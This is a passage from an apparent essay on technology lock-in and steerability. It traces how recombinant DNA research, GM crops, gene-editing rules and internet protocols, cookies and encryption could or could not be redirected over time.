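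Small test reactors have moved much faster. In 2025 the American government set a goal of starting three by 4 July 2026, and companies started four (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). The Department of Energy authorised the tests itself, so the companies did not need an ordinary commercial licence first. The earliest of the four was a "zero-power" test, which sustained a chain reaction without generating useful energy (US Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality*). A government can evidently restart experiments within about a year if it wants to, but a commercial power station is a much bigger project.

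John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, considers three ways a new design might end the dominance of light-water reactors: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market where the new design can improve before competing directly. He doubts that a crisis would help, because people who lose confidence in light water tend to lose confidence in nuclear power altogether. Germany, for example, did not replace its reactors with another kind. Regulation is itself an obstacle, because American safety rules were developed around light water and are very detailed. He finds niches such as remote sites and industrial heat more promising, and very small reactors are an obvious fit for them.

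The choice of reactor design can therefore still be changed, but changing it takes public money, special rules and a lot of time. Buyers will also face the feedback lag again. If Natrium starts on time, the first full year of operating data will arrive in 2032. Any utility that orders another Natrium plant before then will have about as little evidence of how the design performs as reactor buyers had in 1966.

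## When could genetically modified crops have been steered?

Genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, spread through millions of ordinary seed purchases, whereas nuclear power depended on a few buyers who made enormous commitments. But before farmers bought any GM seed, a few people had decided who could own a modified plant and which agencies would check it. Europeans then changed the technology's course after GM products had reached their shops.

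### The 1974 pause and Asilomar

In 1973, biologists learned to copy recombinant DNA inside bacteria, even when some of it came from an animal. In July 1974, eleven American scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with disease-causing bacteria. The scientists admitted that they had few data on the real hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

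In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues invited scientists who were doing or considering such work, along with experts on its hazards, according to their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Twenty-one of the 155 came from the news media. Participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands.

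Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sets out four levels of containment. The lowest requires little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest requires air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait. The agreement was highly corrigible in Collingridge's sense because every rating was provisional and participants wanted precautions to be strictest at the start.

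The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and soon began to relax them (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). By 1978 it had found the original version unnecessarily restrictive. In 1981 it exempted research with one weakened strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. Congress considered much tougher measures, from laboratory licences to a total moratorium, but no bill reached a floor vote in 1977 or 1978.

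By the mid-1990s, scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. That doesn't show that the precautions worked, because a harmless technique would have left the same record without them. Pausing some experiments was still a reasonable gamble. The scientists could foresee very little, but they weren't setting a permanent course for the technology, and if their fears proved groundless, they would have lost only about seven months on those experiments. Stopping was also unusually easy because few laboratories could do the work.

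### What the scientists left out

The biologist David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* also describes how the organisers considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

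Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the later fight over GM crops was about everything the Asilomar conference had excluded. Participants did not discuss deliberately releasing modified organisms, partly because they felt unable to assess the risks. They also did not discuss patents or how the technology might affect farmers and crop diversity. Their published summary contains one sentence warning of possible serious long-term problems in industry, medicine and agriculture.

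Ownership was already an issue. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both men had signed the letter calling for the pause. Two of their collaborators refused to sign away their own claims as inventors, and when one of them asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it. Shortly before the conference, Stanford administrators and biochemists had discussed abandoning the patent or giving it to an outside body. Stanford went ahead, and the patent office granted the patent in 1980. It eventually had more than 200 licensees, according to *1972*, a page from the US government's genome institute (NHGRI).

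So a few people at one university once had the chance to put the basic technique in the public domain, and they seriously considered it. Without forecasting the seed market, they could ask whether anyone should own a method that public funds had largely paid for. Questions about farming were harder, because nobody would produce a GM plant until 1983. A discussion in 1975 of how such plants might affect maize growers would have been mostly guesswork. The narrow agenda also helped a divided group agree in four days. Setting a date for a second, broader meeting would have been more useful than trying to cover everything at the first.

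### Who could own a plant, and who would check it

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a living organism. The case concerned a bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had modified to break down crude oil. Five years later the patent office applied the same reasoning to plants. Seed companies could then forbid farmers to save and replant patented seed, and this restriction drew some of the bitterest complaints about GM crops.

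If one justice had voted the other way, the default would have been no patents on engineered organisms. Congress could have overruled the Court in either case, as the majority acknowledged when it left objections about the dangers of genetic engineering to legislators. By the time farmers felt the effects, companies had invested heavily on the assumption that patents would hold. The Court reopened part of the question in 2013, when it ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a naturally occurring human gene just by isolating it. Engineered genes remained patentable, so the ruling did little for farmers.

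The White House decided how to regulate genetically modified crops in 1986, in a policy called the Coordinated Framework. Officials concluded that existing laws were adequate and that agencies should judge a product by what it is rather than by how it was made. The Environmental Protection Agency would deal with plants that produce their own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture with possible plant pests, and the Food and Drug Administration with food.

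The scientific case for this approach is good, because a poisonous potato is equally dangerous whether it comes from a laboratory or from ordinary breeding. But the agencies had to fit new plants into laws written for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture, for example, had authority over most early GM crops only because their developers had used bits of DNA from plant pathogens. Developers could avoid the department's review by not using such DNA.

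In 1986, officials could have written a new law instead of quickly putting the Framework together from existing ones. The industry was still too small to resist as strongly as it could have ten years later. But officials had little evidence about the crops, since the first field trials of GM plants were only just beginning. The rules they chose then became hard to change. Benbrook (2016), a critic of the Framework, argues in *Enhancements Needed in GE Crop and Food Regulation in the U.S.* that it was flawed from the beginning and has survived largely unchanged because the controversy over biotechnology blocks any reform. The Department of Agriculture rewrote its part in 2020, but a federal court threw out the new rules in December 2024.

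### Why Europe turned back

European lawmakers instead passed a directive in 1990 that created a legal category, the "genetically modified organism", based on how an organism was made. *Technological Risks (GMO, Gene Editing), What Is the Problem With Europe?*, written from a pro-biotechnology standpoint, criticises this definition for suggesting that such organisms are inherently risky. The definition probably did make them an easier target. But the EU still approved GM soybeans for import and several kinds of GM maize between 1996 and 1998. British supermarkets began stocking a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes in early 1996, and it sold well at first.

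In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained them. Officials told the public that the GM soybeans were safe, soon after having been wrong about beef.

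BSE cannot be the whole explanation. Austria banned a GM maize in early 1997, nearly five years before it found its first case of BSE. Campaigners also argued, without relying on BSE, that the new crops helped farmers and seed companies but offered nothing to the people who ate them.

Friends of the Earth put pressure on supermarkets, and in March 1999 Marks & Spencer banned GM ingredients. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes a domino effect in which Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed. Supermarkets were a good target because a few chains bought much of Britain's food, so campaigners needed to persuade only a few buyers. Each chain that banned GM ingredients made the next look worse for holding out, and supermarkets could replace soya or maize ingredients at little cost.

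Governments acted at about the same time. The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products. People call this a de facto moratorium because no law declared it. The table compares these events with the spread of GM soybeans in the United States, using Department of Agriculture figures.

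| Year | GM share of US soybean area | Events in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7% | First GM soybean imports |
| 1998 | 44% | Last approval before the moratorium |
| 1999 | 56% | British supermarkets drop GM ingredients |
| 2001 | 68% | New directive keeps the 1990 definition |
| 2004 | 85% | Labelling rules apply; approvals resume |
| 2024 | 96% | Almost no GM crops in the fields |

The labelling rules required a label on any food in which authorised GM material made up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Companies had to keep records tracing the material from seed to shop. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label.

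The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 the panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay in approving products, and that several countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The complainants had won, but the moratorium was already over, and the ruling did not require supermarkets to stock GM food.

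### Redirected, then stuck

European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops. In 2018 they planted about 121,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize, according to *Investigating the status of transgenic crops in Iran*, nearly all of it in Spain. Spanish farmers planted less in the following years. American farmers planted about 75 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, roughly 600 times the European area. More than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton is now GM.

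The contrast is good evidence that a technology on sale in one region can be stopped in another. Differences in weather, pests and seed companies were far too small to produce a gap of that size. But GM crops had barely entered European fields in 1998, so Europe's farmers had little to give up. Romania is a stricter test because GM crops were already popular there. Its farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of GM soybeans in 2006, but they had to stop when the country joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had not approved the crop for growing. The technology could still be reversed there after it was widely used, though it took a change as large as joining the EU.

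European governments also steered only some features of the technology. They kept GM crops out of fields and used labelling to keep GM foods off the shelves, but *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* points out that Europe imports very large amounts of GM animal feed. About 80% of the world's soybeans are GM, and European farmers would have struggled to replace them. The policies gave people who wanted to avoid eating GM soya most of what they wanted, but did much less for people who objected to growing it anywhere.

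European buyers had some influence in North America too. In 2004 Monsanto gave up a herbicide-tolerant wheat it was about to sell, after American and Canadian farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. No crops had to be uprooted because the wheat was not yet on the market, unlike genetically modified soybeans and maize, which stayed on sale.

Europe's position also hardened. Labels let shoppers refuse GM food, so retailers avoided products that needed them. Farmers then had no reason to plant crops they could not sell, and seed companies had no reason to pay for approvals. Governments rarely reached the weighted majority needed to approve or reject a crop, so applications went undecided for years. In 2013 Monsanto withdrew most of its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation for reasons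 other than safety, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory. By 2017, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania had stopped growing GM maize, leaving Spain and Portugal as the only EU countries that still grew it.

This could have happened even if GM crops were no worse than the alternative. As with keyboards and video formats, each group responded sensibly to what the others did, but here the stable outcome was to stay without the technology.

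### Golden Rice and the cost of steering wrongly

Steering can also do harm, and people have argued about this most fiercely over Golden Rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists working in Europe, announced in 2000 that they had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

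In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, had asked the court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Philippine News Agency) reports that the judges cited the government's duty to protect that right. PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local variety, appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the rice could greatly help poor communities. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

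Opponents of Golden Rice call it risky and unnecessary. PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’*, a statement from a network that campaigns against pesticides, says GM crops threaten biodiversity and farmers would do better with ecological methods. Others add that vitamin capsules and more varied diets already reduce vitamin A deficiency, and that the new gene could spread into traditional varieties whose seed farmers save.

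Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have reviewed the rice and found no safety problem, so the claim that it is dangerous to eat is weak. The doubts about its benefits are more serious, because nobody has yet shown that a population that eats it has less vitamin A deficiency.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Much of that delay was technical. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and field trials in the 2010s found that an early candidate variety yielded less than ordinary rice. The estimate, however, assumes that the rice was nearly ready by the early 2000s. Even if opposition and regulation caused only one year of the delay, the loss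 at the estimated average rate would be about 140,000 years of healthy life, provided the rice works as its developers expect.

Wrongly banning a modified crop and wrongly approving one are both partly irreversible mistakes. A court can lift a ban and a government can withdraw a seed permit in a day, but a child who went blind during the ban will not recover, and the government may not be able to remove the gene from local rice.

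Golden Rice also shows a problem with steering a whole category of crops at once. Most GM crops on the market tolerate herbicides or resist insects, and campaigners mainly had those in mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict rule blocks ten crops, nine of which would each have done 1 unit of harm, while the tenth would have done 12 units of good. The rule is right about 90% of the crops but leaves everyone 3 units worse off. The working definition of steerability assumed that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, which isn't true when the stakes are this uneven. A rule that blocked only the nine harmful crops would be much better.

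### Can Europe's decision be reopened?

In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Breeders can use it to alter a plant's own genes without leaving any DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants were legally GMOs. *Possible EU futures for CRISPR-edited plants* explains that the Court interpreted the 2001 directive according to the circumstances in which legislators had adopted it, against the advice of its advocate general. As a result, a plant with one edited letter of DNA needed full GMO approval, while a plant with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation did not, because breeders had used radiation long enough for the method to be exempt.

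The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the Parliament and member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules divide plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. The Parliament's announcement, which Europe Sun reprinted as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes the first as plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Plants with more extensive changes fall into the second category and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

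AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that the industry welcomed a model it had long wanted, while campaign groups called it deregulation by the back door. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (September 2026) objects that the criteria for the lighter category are not adequate by themselves. The Commission was still consulting that month on what evidence a breeder must supply, so some of the law's practical effect was undecided after its adoption.

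Europe's decision can evidently be reopened, but it took a new technique, gene editing, to prompt the change, and the new rules apply mainly to that technique. Crops that carry genes from unrelated species face the same rules as before. Even an edited plant cannot enter the more lightly regulated category if its makers designed it to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide, the two traits that dominate American GM farming. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti list other limits in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, including restrictions on organic farming and the lack of any equivalent route for edited animals or microorganisms.

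Half a century after Stanford's patent application, the negotiators addressed ownership as well as safety. Ownership was one of the issues Asilomar had left out. *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that companies can patent edited plants, but not traits or sequences that occur in nature, and that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

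According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under GMO law until then. By 2028, sixteen years will have passed since CRISPR gene editing was first described, and ten since the Court's ruling. Breeders elsewhere did not have to wait, so Europe's rigid definition has already put European breeders and farmers at some disadvantage.

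The new labelling rules will make it harder for Europeans to change their minds again. Seed in the lighter category must carry a label, but food made from it need not, according to *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops*. In 1999 a supermarket could respond to its customers by removing labelled or traceable ingredients from its shelves. A retailer that wants to do the same with edited crops in the 2030s will have to trace them back to the seed, and shoppers will have no label showing which foods contain them.

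## When could the internet have been steered?

The internet is a stack of separate technologies, each controlled by different people. Cables and radio links are at the bottom. Above them, the Internet Protocol (IP) gives every computer an address and moves data between networks in small packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that the packets arrive complete and in order. Email, the web and other applications use these protocols, and laws and business models shape what companies do with the applications. In 1996, it was too late to choose the protocols but still early enough to influence online advertising.

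### How TCP/IP won

In the 1970s, IBM and the telephone companies wanted computer networks to imitate telephone calls, with two computers setting up a "virtual circuit" before they exchanged data. A group of researchers including Vint Cerf and Louis Pouzin preferred packets that travelled independently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the contest, the group agreed on a design in 1975, but the telephone engineers who ran the international standards committee rejected it as too risky. Cerf gave up on the committee and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

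ARPA could impose the new TCP/IP protocols on the ARPANET because it paid for the network. In 1982 it twice switched off the old protocol for a day or two as a warning. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocol, and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. The network then had only a few hundred computers.

Anyone judging by official policy would have expected a rival set of standards, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to win. Most governments and large computer companies backed it, and even the American government switched its support to OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers from August 1990.

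But OSI was slow. Any interested party could join its committees, and IBM's representatives used the meetings to protect IBM's business. The committees couldn't settle the argument over virtual circuits, so they included both designs. Manufacturers also had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards, while anyone could use TCP/IP for free, partly because ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems. The engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), commenting on *OSI*, adds that TCP/IP already had users, which made it the more useful network to join.

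American officials thus tried to impose a protocol twice, and only the earlier attempt worked. The two attempts come close to providing the comparison that the studies of lock-in lacked, but they differed in more than timing. ARPA gave people working software, while the Commerce Department told them to buy products that were often late or incomplete.

### Why the early design left out security

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, lists seven goals in order of importance. The network's ability to survive the loss of some of its parts comes first, because the designers had military use in mind. Accounting for who uses the network's resources comes last, and Clark thought a commercial design would have reversed the order. The list does not mention security. In a commentary added in 2013, Clark finds the omission odd and has trouble reconstructing what the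 designers were thinking.

Part of the explanation is that the cryptographic tools were secret. According to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, Cerf recalled that he was working on a secure, classified internet for the National Security Agency in the mid-1970s and could not tell his colleagues about its cryptography. Researchers outside government did not publish a practical method for encrypting messages between strangers until the late 1970s.

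The government went on resisting strong encryption for another two decades. In the 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a weapon, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, agreed to give most foreign users a version with 40-bit keys. Farrell, Badii and colleagues point out in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that the NSA had accepted 56-bit keys twenty years earlier. There are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys for an attacker to try. The officials with the most power over encryption wanted less of it, even while the early internet was easy to change.

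The Aspen Institute's *The Internet Is Broken. Here’s How To Fix It* argues that wrongdoers are hard to trace because packets carry no authentic record of where they came from. A reliable record would also have helped governments trace dissidents, so even with perfect foresight, people would have disagreed about whether to include one.

### Why the middle layer stopped changing

The internet's protocol stack is shaped like an hourglass, because engineers have invented many new kinds of link at the bottom and many new applications at the top, while the few protocols in the middle have barely changed. *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011) proposes a model that produces this shape from a few rules.

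A protocol's value is the total value of whatever uses it in the layer above. It faces competition from another protocol in its own layer if the other serves at least a certain share of the same users. If *r* is its value divided by that of its strongest competitor, and *r* is below 1, the chance that it dies in each round is

e^(−*zr*/(1 − *r*))

where a lower *z* means fiercer competition. Akhshabi and Dovrolis found that the model resembles the internet when *z* is about 0.3 and the share of users needed for competition is about 70%.

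Suppose an established protocol serves 50 applications of equal value. A newcomer that serves 25 of the same ones has an *r* of 0.5 and a 74% chance of dying in each round. If it could start with 45 of them, the chance would be 7%. But if a newcomer with 25 applications shared only 15 of them with the established protocol, the overlap would be 60%, and the two would not compete. Akhshabi and Dovrolis suggest that this is how TCP/IP survived alongside the much more powerful telephone network. TCP/IP carried email and file transfers, which the telephone companies did not offer.

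Competition is most likely to eliminate protocols in the middle layers. Near the top, protocols are specialised and seldom share users. Near the bottom, nearly everything above uses all of them, so their values are similar. In the middle, a protocol may by luck attract far more users than its competitors and displace them. In simulations of 100 rounds, the longest-lived protocol in the narrowest layer almost always lasted at least 50 rounds, while 90% of the others in that layer lasted fewer than 20.

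When Akhshabi and Dovrolis varied the quality of protocols, about 30% of the survivors came from the worse half. Chance alone would have made it 50%, so quality helped but did not decide the outcome. If a strong incumbent also discourages people from launching rivals, which seems realistic, replacing it becomes practically impossible.

Akhshabi and Dovrolis printed their reviewers' objections. One reviewer said the two had known the answer in advance and could adjust the model until it produced that answer. Another thought a worldwide network needs a single system of addresses, and IP was the first to provide one. *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), a blog post from the conference, reports similar complaints that the model doesn't resemble reality. The need for common addresses seems the simpler explanation of why one protocol dominates, but it doesn't explain why that protocol should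 be so hard to replace. The model's prediction about that difficulty can be checked against what happened to IP.

### Thirty years to replace half of IPv4

IPv4, the version of IP that became standard, allows about 4.3 billion addresses (2³²). Cerf chose that number in 1977 for what he considered an experiment. By 1992, with about a million computers connected, engineers could see that the addresses would run out. The board that oversaw internet standards recommended borrowing a protocol with longer addresses from OSI, and the engineers revolted.

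According to IEEE Spectrum, the engineers rejected the proposal out of prejudice against OSI. In another comment on *OSI*, Dave Crocker (2013), who helped to manage the standards process at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen until the board angered everyone by choosing it too soon. If Crocker is right, the engineers were willing to replace the internet's central protocol and objected mainly to who was deciding.

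They then designed IPv6, which has 2¹²⁸ addresses, and published it in the mid-1990s. By then, no agency could order everyone to switch, as ARPA had in 1983. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. Other measures are lower. Tom's Hardware cites a worldwide figure of 43% from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, and APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) warns that adoption is very uneven. The network engineer Randy Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, notes that IPv6 is only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle.

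The ARPANET changed protocols on a fixed date, while the internet has needed about thirty years to get halfway through its move to IPv6. Much of the difference is due to hardening, since millions of organisations now have to act separately, and the rest is due to how little IPv6 offers its adopters. A website that dropped IPv4 today would become unreachable for roughly half its visitors, so websites have to run both protocols and save no money by adding IPv6.

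Akhshabi and Dovrolis were right that IPv6 would struggle because it did the same job as IPv4, but "practically impossible" was too strong. They assumed that a protocol's quality stays constant, but IPv4 got worse because the central pool of unused addresses ran out in 2011 and networks had to share addresses or buy them second-hand. This shortage has done more to spread IPv6 than fifteen years of encouragement did.

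### Who would own the network, and who would answer for its content

The US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main long-distance network, the backbone, and did not allow commercial traffic on it until 1992. In April 1995 it shut the backbone down, and commercial carriers took over. Congress had considered an alternative in 1994, but did not pass Senator Daniel Inouye's bill to reserve up to 20% of telecommunications companies' capacity for free public uses, such as education.

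The NSF and Congress could have chosen differently, and they did not need to predict the web to decide whether to guarantee capacity for schools and libraries. It is much less clear whether a public lane would have changed what people now dislike about the internet, because their complaints are mostly about the companies that use the network, not those that carry the traffic. The rules for carriers could also still be changed later, though the changes did not last. In 2015, American regulators required carriers to treat all traffic equally. They dropped the requirement in 2017 and restored it in 2024, but a court struck it down in January 2025.

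The law on harmful content took shape almost as quickly. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A court had earlier excused a rival that did not moderate, so services had a reason to leave everything up. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post and protects services that remove material in good faith. The House approved it 420 to 4, and it became law in February 1996.

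An obvious alternative was to make services liable only if they ignored a complaint. Congress chose roughly that rule for copyright in 1998, and the EU adopted it for illegal content generally in 2000. Courts could perhaps have read Section 230 in a similar way, but a federal appeals court rejected that reading in 1997. Three judges therefore did much to shape the rule a year after Congress passed the law.

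Cox and Wyden understood the problem they faced, but they could not have known that services would one day use software to choose what billions of people see. The same American platforms came to dominate Europe under its stricter rule, which suggests that the choice mattered less than people on both sides tend to assume. But those platforms had developed under American law, so Europe's experience cannot show what would have happened if the United States had chosen the stricter rule too.

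### The cookie

Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, invented the web cookie in 1994. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that the site can recognise them later, for example to remember what is in their shopping basket. When a web page includes an advertisement from another company's server, that company can set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie, and recognise the same person on every site that carries its advertisements.

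The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body of engineers that writes internet standards, noticed the problem early and in a 1997 standard told browser makers to block third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers nearly everyone used, left third-party cookies on. Montulli later argued that blocking them would have driven advertisers to tracking methods that users could not see or control.

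Malleability and foresight were both high in this case. Two companies could have followed the standard by changing a default setting, and engineers had already described the harm and the remedy. The opposition was still small, as American online advertising brought in less than $300 million in 1996, compared with about $259 billion in 2024. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, asked Congress for an online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one.

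Browser makers could have limited the tracking of people from one site to another by blocking these cookies, but this would not have prevented an internet paid for by advertising. Search engines can sell advertisements based on what somebody has just typed, and social networks can sell them based on what their own users do. The main alternative was for readers to pay. The designers of the web's basic protocol reserved a code, 402, for "Payment Required", but no common way of making small payments caught on.

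The setting is technically as easy to change as it was in 1997, and Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox now block most tracking cookies by default. But commercial interests had become entrenched around the cookie by 2020, when Google announced that Chrome, the most popular browser, would phase out third-party cookies. Google later abandoned the plan. It earns most of its money from advertising, and regulators worried that the change would hurt its smaller competitors.

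### Web encryption after 2013

Browsers could handle encrypted connections from the mid-1990s, but most web traffic was still unencrypted in 2013. To encrypt its traffic, a site needed a certificate, a digital document that proves to a browser that it has reached the right site. Certificates usually cost money, and the digital rights group EFF considers the difficulty of installing them a bigger barrier than the price.

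In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, which revealed surveillance on a scale that shocked internet engineers. In May 2014, after a debate of more than a thousand emails, the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its protocols should resist. Engineers then worked to encrypt more of the information that connections had exposed.

The practical remedy was a free service called Let's Encrypt, which issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its software obtains and installs certificates automatically. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), the non-profit that runs it, credits five initial sponsors. One of them, IdenTrust, vouched for the new certificates so that existing browsers would accept them. Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and a billion by 2020.

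In Firefox data, the share of connections that were encrypted rose from under 30% to about 80% in roughly five years, and to about 95% in the United States. The annual letter from ISRG (2025), the group behind Let's Encrypt, puts the starting point at 39%, presumably because it counts from a later date. Let's Encrypt was only one cause of the rise, because Google also began ranking unencrypted sites lower in its search results.

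Snowden's disclosures made encryption more urgent, but the people behind Let's Encrypt were already working on a remedy. They had founded their organisation the month before the first article appeared.

Encryption spread much faster than IPv6 because browsers already supported it, so a site could adopt it alone and benefit at once. The main obstacle was the cost and trouble of certificates, which a small organisation could remove. Web traffic was therefore easier to steer in 2015 than in 2005, at least in this respect.

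It also helped that encryption did not threaten the largest web companies. It hides data from anyone watching the connection, but the website at the other end can still read it. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the look back at Snowden, regards much of the advertising industry's data collection as pervasive monitoring too. He observes that engineers have been far less annoyed by such monitoring when their own employers do it.

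### What later laws changed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Companies need consent or another legal basis to use personal data, people can ask to see or delete what a company holds about them, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Engineers had tried for years, without success, to stop the public register of domain names from exposing owners' personal details. Farrell and colleagues report that the register's overseer had to adopt a privacy-compliant policy once the GDPR was law.

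Its effect on tracking was smaller. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, for visitors from the EU, the sites' use of outside technology companies fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though some effect lasted among advertising firms. Advertising based on personal data continued, and when the EU's highest court rejected other legal grounds for it in 2023, Meta, Facebook's owner, asked Europeans either to consent or to pay for an ad-free version.

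The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, regulates how companies run their services. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, submit to independent audits and offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. They may not use profiling to target advertisements at children. But the Act kept the EU's rule from 2000 on when platforms are liable for users' posts. In December 2025, X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, not for the effects of its feed.

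Australia has taken a blunter approach, requiring major platforms since 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. By mid-January they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but early surveys suggest that most children kept using the platforms.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had faced an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, as one would expect if the law had a small effect, but the groups were small.

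The national regulator reached a similar result with a larger survey. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban* (2026), the survey found that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as before the ban, and that their parents knew less about their use. The regulator blamed the companies' weak age checks. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign that children switched to them because of the ban.

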